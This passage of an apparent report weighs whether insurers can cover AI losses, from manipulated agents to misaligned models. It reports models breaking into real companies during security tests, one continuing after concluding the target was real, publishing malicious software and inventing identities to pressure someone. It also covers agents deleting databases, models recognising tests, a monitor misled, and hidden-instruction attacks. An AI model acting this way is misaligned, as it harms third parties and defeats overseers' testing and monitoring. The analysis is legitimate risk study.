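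Reducing the risk before insuring it can save money. Suppose manipulation of an AI agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, so that cover would cost at least $100,000. If employee approval costs $30,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.2 per cent, the expected loss falls to $4,000. The company would save $66,000 if its premium fell by the same amount as the expected loss. It has little reason to make the change if the premium stays the same, and Leung and colleagues find no sign that current products price an agent's design directly. They want insurers to consider the design when choosing clients and setting conditions, but do not say that insurers should never pay for such losses.

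Willison's rule concerns only stolen data, but an agent that can pay invoices might send money to a criminal without revealing anything private. A cap on payments would do more to limit that loss.

Leung and colleagues also rate these losses as independent, which seems too optimistic because the same wording may work on every agent that uses a particular model, and one popular web page could reach many of them. Trout and colleagues similarly note that employees fall for phishing too, but no single update changes how all of them think at once.

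It is also unclear which policy should pay. Cyber policies usually cover unauthorised access, whereas a manipulated AI agent uses access that the company gave it. Under a specialist AI policy, the same event may count as a model failure. Leung and colleagues expect cyber policies to remain the main cover, with AI policies adding to them.

### A customer who misuses a developer's model

In the third case, the developer is the insured and its customer is the wrongdoer. The victims are often strangers who never agreed to the developer's terms, so the liability caps in those terms do not bind them.

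The first difficulty is that a developer's legal liability for misuse is uncertain. In a typical negligence case, the victims would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the harm. A criminal's deliberate act can break the chain of causation, but often not if the developer should have foreseen it. Courts have only begun to apply such rules to AI models. Legislators can also change the insured loss even if the harm stays the same. In 2005, for example, the US Congress reduced gun makers' liability by protecting them from most lawsuits over crimes involving their products.

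An insurer therefore has to multiply several guesses. Suppose it estimates a 1 per cent yearly chance of a major attack involving the client's model, a 20 per cent chance that victims could prove the model made a difference, and a 20 per cent chance that a court would then hold the developer liable. With a $300 million limit, the expected payout is $120,000 a year. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be between about $4,400 and $3.2 million.

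The second difficulty is that neither the insurer nor the developer can choose most of the people who create the risk. If a model has 500 million users and one in ten million wants to cause mass harm, that is 50 people. The developer can monitor users and ban them, but a banned user may open another account, and a developer cannot ban people from a model it has released for anyone to download. Restricting access gives developers more control and lowers the risk, but it also excludes most potential customers. For example, Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, to a limited group so that defenders could repair their systems.

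The possible size of the loss is a third difficulty. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, which they think would include AI-enabled bioterrorism. They put US losses from the COVID-19 pandemic at about $20 trillion, more than 60,000 times the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly arranged. A policy limit would protect the developer's insurer from most of such a loss, but the developer would go bankrupt and nearly all victims would go uncompensated. The same event might also lead to claims on the insurer's other policies.

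Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers "will always struggle" to price or control criminal misuse, partly because insurance can encourage criminals. That reason applies to ransomware, where a policy can increase the ransom, but hardly to terrorists, who gain nothing from an AI developer's insurance.

### How far does the comparison with crime insurance go?

Insurers have long covered burglary, fraud and ransomware, so a loss can be insured even if an outsider caused it deliberately. This precedent applies well to ordinary AI-assisted crime, where the client, the policy and usually the method are familiar. It applies less well to manipulated AI agents, because an attacker can rehearse on an exact copy of the agent's model, which isn't possible with an employee.

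Liability insurers have paid for crimes committed by a client's customers. After a guest at an MGM hotel in Las Vegas carried out a mass shooting in 2017, MGM Resorts agreed to pay victims up to $800 million, and its insurers paid most of that. The $800 million is 16 times the highest limit on a specialist AI policy. Insurers could therefore plausibly cover a developer against claims over ordinary frauds and hacks, once courts have decided who is liable. The precedent does not extend to a biological attack, which could harm far more people than a shooting at a hotel.

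### The six criteria

| Criterion | Criminals use AI against a client | An outsider manipulates the client's agent | A customer misuses a developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance occurrence** | Met | Partly met: the client may know that its design invites attack | Met, unless the developer knew of the misuse and let it continue |
| **Assessable probability and severity** | Partly met: insurers have claims data, but attacks are changing quickly | Not met until the design limits what a manipulated agent can do | Not met |
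| **Independence** | Met for most frauds, but not for flaws in common software | Doubtful when many agents share a model | Not met: there are few developers, and one ruling could affect them all |
| **Bounded maximum loss** | Met if the insurer also limits widespread events | Met on the same condition | Met for the policy, but not for the developer or its victims |
| **Affordable premium** | Met so far | Uncertain: a safer design may cost less than cover | Possible for low limits, but not for catastrophes |
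| **Absence of intent or moral hazard** | Largely met if the insurer requires basic security | Partly met: an insured client has less reason to restrict its agent | Partly met: an insured developer may spend less on safeguards |

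## Can losses from misaligned AI be insured?

Insurers can probably treat small losses from misaligned AI as accidents, because nobody intends them and they happen often enough for insurers to count them. Large losses are harder to insure because a capable system pursuing the wrong aim can keep trying after a safeguard stops it, and thousands of companies may run copies of the same system. Insurance could not compensate anyone for the worst outcomes that AI researchers discuss, because no insurers or policyholders would be left.

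### Accident or attack?

When Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, the loss was a matter of chance for both companies, as in an accident. Unlike a ransomware gang, a misaligned system also gains nothing from its victim's insurance.

Mild misalignment is common enough to measure. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that an automated classifier flagged roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the training episodes it checked for five Claude models. In those episodes, the model's reasoning acknowledged a constraint, such as an instruction, and then produced a convenient reason to ignore it. An insurer can use a frequency like this, just as it can use the rate at which a fraud detector misses fraud.

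In other respects misalignment resembles an attack. When a safeguard blocks a capable system, the system may look for another route, as an attacker might. It may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so good test results may be weak evidence that it is safe. And thousands of copies might go wrong under the same conditions, much as a worm can exploit the same flaw on many computers.

### Break-ins during tests

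Between July and September 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. The first was OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

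In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside contractor, had built the exercises. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally stop Anthropic's released models from carrying out cyberattacks. Anthropic found three incidents in July and a fourth in August:

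- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Four separate runs attacked the same company.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
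- **An internal research model** could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Meta announced a similar incident on 6 August. A misconfiguration at Irregular had let one of Meta's models reach the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Meta said it was still investigating.

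On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again during an Irregular exercise. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public source in the other two.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate set of incidents in August. Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and one agent had invented online identities to pressure someone into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, so there was no configuration error this time.

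### Motive and concealment

Google called its incidents "mistaken identity" and did not consider them misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Google stressed that Gemini had stopped each time it realised a target was real. Opus 4.7 made the same mistake about a company's name, but in all four runs it eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the company was real and continued anyway.

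In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the models stated. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no aims beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide evidence. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the same incidents.

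The September view rests partly on an experiment with Mythos 5. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of the evidence. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the malicious software. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that possibility 88 per cent of the time instead of about 11 per cent, but it went ahead with publishing about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet.

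If the model had mistaken a real company for a fictional one, the loss would clearly be an accident. The replays suggest something worse, because better evidence changed what the model said more than what it did. An insurer would call that recklessness in a person, which is still some way short of intending harm. Motive is also hard to establish. Anthropic described the same events in two different ways within six weeks, even though it had the full records and could rerun the models. An insurer handling an ordinary claim would have far less evidence.

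### The reported losses

Claims Journal wrote in late August that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents had caused no reported damage. That seems to understate the harm, since Opus 4.7 deleted records, though from a database of only several hundred rows. Gemini reportedly took no information from the companies it entered (Kerns 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The victims will still have had to investigate, and cyber policies usually cover that cost.

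The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the break-ins. The January incident went undiscovered until August. A company cannot claim for an intrusion it doesn't know about, so insurers' early claims figures may understate how common misalignment is.

Insurers could not reliably estimate how often such incidents happen from the developers' records either. The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But many of those runs may have given the model no way to reach a real company. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its rules, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. That figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the software running the exercise was set up to provoke bad behaviour. An insurer would need to know how often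 clients' agents meet such conditions, and Anthropic says it does not know.

### What the incidents suggest for insurers

Most of the evidence favours treating misalignment as a kind of accident. Human configuration errors started the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and at least Anthropic's models stayed within their assigned task. Developers also seem able to reduce misalignment, as engineers reduced the risk of fire in buildings. In the simulated exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 per cent of runs, which is still high but well below 82 per cent.

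The models' persistence looks more like an attack. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions during its incident, trying one approach after another. When researchers simulated a safeguard that blocked it, the model often tried a simple variation and was blocked again. The research model turned to other companies after failing to reach its target. Even an insurer that prices misalignment like an accident should therefore assume that a safeguard has to withstand many attempts.

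This evidence may not fully apply to ordinary clients, because the models in the exercises were told to attack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use, and says that the safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But another of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. If the same mistake can defeat two safeguards, they give less protection together than they appear to.

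### When a model can recognise a test

The earlier estimate, that an agent with 10,000 faultless test runs fails at most 0.03 per cent of the time, assumes that the agent behaves the same way in real use. Suppose instead that it recognises 99 per cent of the tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 runs would then be informative, and the true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent. For a client whose agent takes 10 million actions a year, the upper estimate rises from 3,000 failures a year to about 300,000. Running more tests of the same kind would help little, and the insurer would not know which tests the agent had recognised.

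Tests can also overstate the danger a model poses. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly stated that the environment was fake, so they may be less dangerous in real use than the results suggest. But Mythos 5 had reached the same conclusion on the real internet, where it was wrong. An insurer therefore can't simply add a safety margin to the test results, because it doesn't know whether they overstate or understate the danger.

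Before these incidents, Anthropic had also never tested a model on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. An insurer relying on Anthropic's pre-release tests would have missed the problem too.

### One condition, 1,000 copies

Suppose 1,000 insured companies run agents built on one model. In the independent case, each has a separate 1 per cent chance per year of a misalignment failure costing $1 million. In the shared case, there is a 1 per cent chance that some rare condition, such as an unusual kind of instruction in a common software update, makes all 1,000 agents fail at once. In the last column, the shared condition is one-tenth as likely, but each failure costs ten times as much.

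| | Independent failures | Shared condition | Rarer, costlier shared condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance for each company | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Loss per failure | $1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | $99 million | $316 million |
| Claims in a one-in-200 year | $19 million | $1 billion | Nothing |
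| Largest plausible bill | About $25 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |

The insurer needs $9 million of capital beyond its expected claims if failures are independent, and $990 million under the shared condition. If capital costs 8 per cent a year, the shared condition raises the premium before expenses from about $10,700 to $89,200 per company, although the average loss is the same.

The last column shows a weakness in the one-in-200 standard. The shared failure happens once in 1,000 years on average, so the standard by itself requires no capital for it. The insurer could collect a little over $10 million a year, report excellent results for decades and then owe $10 billion. A widespread-event limit of $25,000 per company would cut that bill to $25 million, but the clients would bear the rest of the loss.

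Copies of a model do not always act identically, because the software chooses its output partly at random, but an insurer can still face a large total loss when the same condition affects them all. Suppose the shared condition reaches all 1,000 companies and each agent has a 31 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss, the rate at which Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's exercise. The insurer should expect 310 failures, and the number will nearly always fall between 280 and 340. Once the condition has occurred, the law of large numbers makes the total loss more predictable but does not reduce the expected bill of roughly $310 million.

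Covering companies that use different models could help more. In the same exercise, the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82 per cent for Mythos 5, both made by the same developer. But Sabin reports that the same security problems at Irregular led to incidents at several developers. If a problem starts at a shared supplier, the different models used by an insurer's clients may still fail together.

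### How large a loss could insurers cover?

The harms from misaligned AI vary widely in scale. An everyday failure, such as a deleted database, might cost from a few hundred dollars to a few million. In a loss-of-control event, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop it, the damage could reach tens of billions of dollars. Some researchers also take seriously the possibility that misaligned AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

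| Criterion | Everyday failure | Loss of control costing tens of billions | No insurer or claimant left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance occurrence** | Met, unless the client ignored a known fault | Met for most clients, but open to dispute for a developer that had seen warnings | Met, but only in a formal sense |
| **Assessable probability and severity** | Partly met: tests may not match real use | Not met | Not met |
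| **Independence** | Met for faults in one client's set-up, but not for faults in a shared model | Not met | Not met |
| **Bounded maximum loss** | Met if the insurer limits widespread events | Met for each policy, but not for the victims | Not met |
| **Affordable premium** | Probably met | Not met for full cover | Not met: no premium could pay for it |
| **Absence of intent or moral hazard** | Partly met | Partly met: losses beyond the developer's assets fall on others | Not met: insurance cannot make the developer bear the loss |

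Everyday failures do not violate any of the criteria outright. Knowing that a model sometimes misbehaves does not make its next failure uninsurable, just as a carmaker that knows some of its brakes will fail can still buy liability cover. Moral hazard is a more serious concern, because developers have to weigh alignment against other qualities that customers want. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that rewarded it for stopping at legitimate obstacles. Anthropic released the version without this training because employees found it much more usable and tests showed only a small difference in alignment. It now calls leaving out the training a mistake. A fully insured developer would have had even less reason to choose the safer version, and an insurer that saw the same test results would have had little basis for charging a higher premium for the other.

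Private insurers can bear losses of tens of billions of dollars. Hurricane Ian cost them roughly $50 billion in 2022, but they had long storm records to help them prepare, and no such record exists for loss of control. Suppose an insurer estimates a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $30 billion event. Expected claims are $30 million a year, but holding $30 billion in reserve at 8 per cent costs $2.4 billion a year. A reinsurer could reduce this by using the same capital to back cover for other disasters that are unlikely to happen in the same year. If the cost were split equally across ten unrelated risks, the share for loss of control would be $240 million a year, still eight times its expected claims.

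But a loss-of-control event might be linked to an insurer's other risks. If it disrupted electricity or payments, it could produce claims on many kinds of policy and reduce the value of the insurer's investments at the same time. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They think insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but even a $5 billion policy would pay only a sixth of a $30 billion loss. They look instead to catastrophe bonds, government backstops and other special arrangements to cover loss of control.

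The most extreme outcomes are uninsurable for a more basic reason than missing data. Insurance moves money from people who escaped a loss to people who did not, and in these outcomes nobody would escape. Even a perfectly informed insurer would not charge for the full harm, because it cannot lose more than it has. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion sells a developer unlimited cover. It would charge the same premium for a one-in-10,000 annual chance of a $30 billion disaster as for the same chance of human extinction, because either would cost it its whole $10 billion, an average of $1 million a year.

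## Is a loss caused by an autonomous agent malicious under the policy?

Cover for a loss caused by an AI agent usually depends on whether somebody gained unauthorised access, whether a computer failed by accident, or whether the policyholder intended the damage. Which test applies varies with the policy's wording, and few policies include a test of whether the agent itself meant harm. Insurers wrote the existing tests for hackers and careless employees. An agent that misuses access its owner gave it resembles both, and courts do not yet appear to have ruled on such a case.

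In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The agent broke safety rules, but it used a valid access token with too many permissions. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) points out that there was no attacker, so there may have been nothing to trigger coverage.

### How policies sort causes

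Some cyber policies pay only after a security breach, while others also cover system failure, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. A form used by the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund covers lost income that results from a "Security Breach". Beazley's *Renewal Schedule* (2026) for the British Kendo Association covers lost income after a "Security Breach or System Failure", but pays to restore data only after a Security Breach. It covers failures at a supplier only if there is "an unintentional and unplanned interruption" of the supplier's computers. Its liability cover also applies to the "theft, loss, or Unauthorised Disclosure" of personal information, which doesn't require a hacker.

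Under that policy, PocketOS could probably have claimed for income lost after the first eight hours, but might have had to pay to rebuild its databases. Salangsang's warning is therefore right about only part of the loss, at least for clients with system failure cover.

Under liability policies, the relevant intent is the policyholder's. The standard American general liability form excludes injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". The form does not treat electronic data as tangible property, so this exclusion matters mainly when an agent causes physical harm, for example by overriding a machine's controls.

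Property insurers at Lloyd's use two clauses from 2019, LMA5400 and LMA5401. *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure* (Seaman, 2020) reproduces their main wording. Both clauses distinguish a "Cyber Act", which is "an unauthorised, malicious or criminal act" involving a computer, from a "Cyber Incident", which is an error, omission or failure involving one. LMA5401, the Lloyd's Market Association's *Property Cyber and Data Exclusion*, excludes losses from both. LMA5400 does too, but restores cover for a fire or explosion that results directly from a Cyber Incident, as long as no Cyber Act contributed. It therefore covers a factory fire caused directly by a computer fault, but not one caused by a hacker.

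The association still lists both clauses in *Cyber Clauses* (2026), and Lockton's *Cyber Property Damage* notes that most property policies now contain some cyber exclusion. These exclusions vary in scope. PropertyCasualty360's *FP 10 20 06 25 Cyber Incident Exclusion Analysis* (2025) explains an American farm form that excludes damage from three kinds of attack but still provides coverage if an attack starts a fire.

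### Whose state of mind counts?

"Expected or intended" refers to the policyholder's state of mind, and "malicious" to the attacker's. "Unauthorised" requires only a lack of permission. Because LMA5400 joins its three adjectives with "or", an unauthorised act counts as a Cyber Act even if nobody meant any harm.

The insurance market has often described the clause more narrowly. BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), a broker's guide, describes a Cyber Act simply as a malicious action. The Lloyd's bulletin *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* likewise divides cyber risks into malicious and non-malicious. A policyholder whose AI agent exceeded its permissions could cite these descriptions to argue that the clause requires malice. Courts tend to resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favour, as the New Jersey judges did for Merck, but the "or" in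 this clause is not very ambiguous.

Software is not a legal person, so the law does not normally ascribe intent to it, but a court can ask what the people who made or used it knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), computer programs had traded a cryptocurrency at about 250 times its market price, and Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. The case was about a contract, not insurance, and the programs followed fixed rules, whereas a developer cannot predict a language model's actions in the same way.

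Employees may be a better comparison. In 2018 California's Supreme Court considered a construction company accused of negligently hiring and supervising an employee who had sexually abused a student. The court held that the company's liability could arise from an accident under its insurance policy, even though the employee had acted deliberately. By the same reasoning, a company that supervises an agent badly does not intend everything the agent does.

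The company's own knowledge still matters. If an agent has already deleted two databases and the company leaves it running, an insurer can plausibly call the third deletion "expected". Under many cyber policies, only what senior people knew counts. Beazley's form defines a "Control Group" of directors, officers, senior lawyers and risk managers, and an AI agent would not belong to it.

### Four cases under the same policies

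Suppose a manufacturer has a cyber policy worded like Beazley's, a property policy with one of the two Lloyd's clauses, and a general liability policy with no AI exclusion. It could suffer any of these events:

- **Mistaken deletion:** The company's agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong database.
- **Hidden instructions:** An outsider plants text on a web page, and the company's agent obeys it and sends out customer records.
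- **Security repair:** The company tells its agent to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one instead, moves through the network and exposes customer records. Claims Journal uses a similar example.
- **Outside agent:** Another company's agent breaks in, although no human told it to.

To test every clause, suppose each event also damages some data, stops production for two days and disables a temperature control, causing a fire that injures a visitor.

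| Loss and deciding words | Mistaken deletion | Hidden instructions | Security repair | Outside agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restoring data:** "Security Breach" | Probably not covered | Disputed | Disputed | Covered |
| **Lost income:** "Security Breach or System Failure" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| **Customers' claims:** "theft, loss, or Unauthorised Disclosure" | Covered if personal records are lost | Covered | Covered | Covered if personal records are lost or exposed |
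| **Fire damage, LMA5400:** "unauthorised, malicious or criminal act" | Covered | Excluded | Disputed | Probably excluded |
| **Fire damage, LMA5401:** any Cyber Act or Cyber Incident | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| **Visitor's injury:** "expected or intended" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The company will find it hard to recover the cost of restoring data if the agent was authorised to access the system. It could argue that cyber policies commonly treat an employee who steals data as an unauthorised user, even one with a valid password. That argument fits the repair agent, which went beyond its task, better than the agent that only made a mistake.

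After the attack with hidden instructions, the two insurers would benefit from opposite arguments. The cyber insurer could say that nobody broke in, because the agent used its own access. The property insurer could say that the outsider committed a malicious act through the agent. If both arguments succeeded, the company would recover neither the cost of its data nor the fire damage. The company has a good argument against the cyber insurer, because the outsider had no permission to use its systems by any route.

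The repair agent creates two problems under LMA5400. The property insurer can call the agent's intrusion "unauthorised", because the company asked only for repairs. The clause also withdraws fire cover if the fire is connected with action taken in "controlling, preventing, suppressing or remediating any Cyber Act", and fixing security flaws is arguably a way of preventing one. The company could therefore lose its fire cover because of an innocent mistake by a security agent, but not because of the same mistake by a bookkeeping agent. The company could answer that no Cyber Act was under way, so there was nothing to prevent.

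The outside agent is the simplest case under the cyber policy because it had no permission to enter, like the AI models that entered real companies' systems during tests in 2026. The company doesn't have to establish who sent the agent, whereas an insurer relying on a war exclusion would. But the lack of permission probably also makes the break-in a Cyber Act, so LMA5400 would exclude the fire. The company's best argument against that exclusion is that only a person or an organisation can commit an "act".

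A test of purpose could give a different answer. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Marine Cyber Endorsement* (LMA5403) excludes losses from the use of a computer "as a means for inflicting harm". If the outside agent broke in only to finish a task, a shipowner could argue that nobody used it to inflict harm. The BMS guide says this clause still excludes accidental cyber events, but the clause's second paragraph preserves cover for them.

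### What insurers did in 2026

By August 2026 MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber wordings, according to Claims Journal. Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA expects that insurers will have to keep reviewing them as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, thinks cyber policies will cover some losses caused by agents, but sees more difficulty where there is "no conventional attacker".

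The exclusions under discussion go beyond the shared-model failures that Jenny Soubra of Verisk mentioned. Another concern is that when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, some insurers may class the loss as a non-cyber event. For example, a purchasing agent that orders ten times too much steel has not leaked data or interrupted a computer.

On 17 September, Beazley confirmed explicit AI cover in its cyber and technology errors-and-omissions policies (Insurance Journal, *Markets/Coverages*, 2026). The new wording mentions AI-related events but keeps them within the existing cover (Insurance Age, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*, 2026). Rosanes notes that the endorsement deals with attackers' AI but leaves open questions about the client's own AI (*What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*, 2026).

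A week later Beazley added two endorsements for the client's own AI. Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) reports that one covers allegations that the client's use of AI broke regulations, and the other covers lost earnings when the client has to shut an AI system down. Recamara (2026), in *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*, describes these shutdowns as voluntary. Cover for voluntary shutdowns is useful because a company that stops a misbehaving agent has chosen to interrupt its own systems, and an insurer might otherwise say the interruption was not "unintentional".

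An endorsement from the cyber insurer Coalition adds the "AI security event" to its policies. Insurtech Insights describes this as a failure of computer security caused by AI. The wording makes clear that an attacker's use of AI does not remove cover. It may not help a company like PocketOS, because an agent that deletes data with valid access has not necessarily breached any security.

Insurers are also limiting what they pay. QBE and Beazley have drafted tighter limits for some AI claims, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Life Insurance International. QBE now has a sublimit for "LLM jacking", in which criminals break into a company's language model to use it without paying. Salangsang warns that a client with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 of it for AI.

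Clients may still not know which insurer to call. In September the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI losses: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. They said each involves different policies, but Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that they did not name those policies.

### What does "arising out of" AI mean?

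If the manufacturer's liability policy had one of the new AI exclusions, cover for the visitor's injury would be in doubt. These exclusions apply regardless of motive, usually to losses that arose "out of" AI. It is unclear how close the connection between the AI and the loss has to be.

Suppose a builder uses a language model to write an estimate, and a wall later falls on a passer-by because of bad mortar. The wall would have fallen even if the builder had not used the model. The link to AI would be much stronger if the model had also miscalculated how much weight the wall could bear, and the wall would have stood without that mistake. Many American courts interpret "arising out of" to require little more than that the harm would not have happened otherwise.

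Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, written by lawyers who act for policyholders, offers several arguments for cover. Some courts have found cover despite an exclusion when the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. An insurer with a duty to defend its client generally has to defend the whole lawsuit, even if only some of the allegations involve AI. Courts may also refuse to apply an exclusion so broad that it "swallows" the cover the client bought. This last argument is stronger for a company that uses AI in everything it does than for the builder, who would still have plenty of cover.

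The definition of AI matters as much as the causal link. Under the standard American exclusions, an agent built on a language model seems to count as generative AI even when it deletes a file, because the definition depends on whether the system can create content. Trout and colleagues consider this definition workable for an exclusion, but suggest that policies offering AI coverage should distinguish agents from systems that only produce content.

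Some exclusions also apply to other people's AI. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to Lloyd's insurers, reproduces an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising out of the use of AI "by any person or entity". Under that wording, a company with no AI of its own could lose liability cover for claims resulting from a break-in by someone else's agent. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* advises clients to negotiate the removal of the phrase "arising out of" from their policies, or to obtain exceptions for incidental use of AI and for security failures.

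### When do repeated errors count as one event?

The payout can depend on whether repeated errors count as one loss, as in the earlier example of 3,000 cheap failures. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that approves an entire run of defective products. Policies address such losses with aggregation clauses, which combine related claims. Beazley's clause treats claims from "related, repeated or continuing acts, errors, omissions or events" as a single claim.

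This can help either side. Suppose each customer's claim is for $40,000, and the policy has a $25,000 retention and a $1 million limit for each claim:

| Customers with a claim | Total loss | Insurer pays if claims are separate | Insurer pays if they are one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $800,000 | $300,000 | $775,000 |
| 100 | $4 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |

With 20 customers, the company wants a single claim so that it bears the retention only once, but with 100 it wants separate claims so that it can use the limit more than once.

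The best-known dispute of this kind was over the World Trade Center, which was insured for about $3.5 billion per event. Juries decided that the two aircraft strikes were one event for some insurers and two for others, because the insurers had agreed to different wordings.

To decide whether losses count as one claim, courts often consider whether they happened close together in time and place, which Trout and colleagues think works poorly for digital losses. The right replacement for this test is not obvious. Nearly everything an agent gets wrong in a year could be one claim if using the same model is enough to connect two errors, but there could be dozens of claims if the errors must come from the same faulty document or instruction. When an agent is blocked and tries two more ways into a system, an insurer could also count either one continuing act or three separate ones.

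Aggregation also affects which year's policy pays. Beazley's clause treats all related claims as if they were made on the date of the first one. PropertyCasualty360 (2021) describes a similar rule in a standard American cyber form. Suppose a faulty agent leads to one claim in December and 99 more after the policy renews in January. All 100 fall under the old policy and share its limit. The company cannot use the new policy's limit for these claims, but an AI exclusion added in January would not apply to them.

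### Two ways to rewrite the trigger

Insurers could define a trigger by what happened to the client's data and computers, whatever the motive. If Beazley's form covered the cost of restoring data after a System Failure as well as a Security Breach, the manufacturer could probably recover that cost in all four cases. The insurer would still need to exclude damage that the client's managers intended, but it would not have to decide what an agent was trying to do. That would avoid many disputes, since even Anthropic, with full records, changed its explanation of its own models' behaviour.

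The broader trigger would cost more. Suppose a company has a 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack and a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure by its own agent, and either would cost $500,000. Expected claims are $5,000 a year if the policy covers only attacks and $15,000 if it covers both. The insurer would need to ask companies whether they use agents, or those that don't would pay for those that do. A trigger based on damaged data or stopped computers still would not cover the unwanted steel.

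A clause that ignores motive does not always help the client. The International Underwriting Association's absolute exclusion, which Seaman also reproduces, removes cover for losses caused by "the use or operation of any Computer System". It would exclude all four fire claims without any inquiry into motive.

The other remedy is separate cover for what a client's agents do by themselves, and it could cover bad decisions. Only companies that use agents would pay for the extra $10,000 in expected claims, and the insurer could test each agent before setting a price. Trout and colleagues also argue that dedicated cover lets insurers see their AI losses and learn from them.

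But separate cover gives insurers a new boundary to dispute. After the attack with hidden instructions, the cyber insurer could blame the agent and the AI insurer could blame the outsider. Property insurance has had similar problems. When the Lloyd's clauses removed cyber losses, some insurers sold "write-back" policies to restore the cover. According to BMS, these often excluded accidents and lost data, and they paid only after the first insurer had refused.

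A trigger that ignores motive seems better for restoring data and replacing lost income, because the client needs the money quickly and the bill is the same whoever caused the damage. Separate AI cover makes more sense for bad decisions and for liability to other people, where the possible loss depends heavily on what the client allows its agent to do. A client that buys both cyber and AI cover could ask for a term requiring the cyber insurer to pay first and agree afterwards with the AI insurer how to split the cost.

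## Could insurers regulate AI safety?

Insurers can try to prevent losses by choosing which companies to cover and on what terms. They could probably get many businesses that use AI to adopt basic precautions, as cyber insurers did with multifactor authentication after 2020. They are less likely to make frontier developers guard against catastrophes, because an insurer gains only from preventing losses it would otherwise have to pay for.

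### How insurers change conduct

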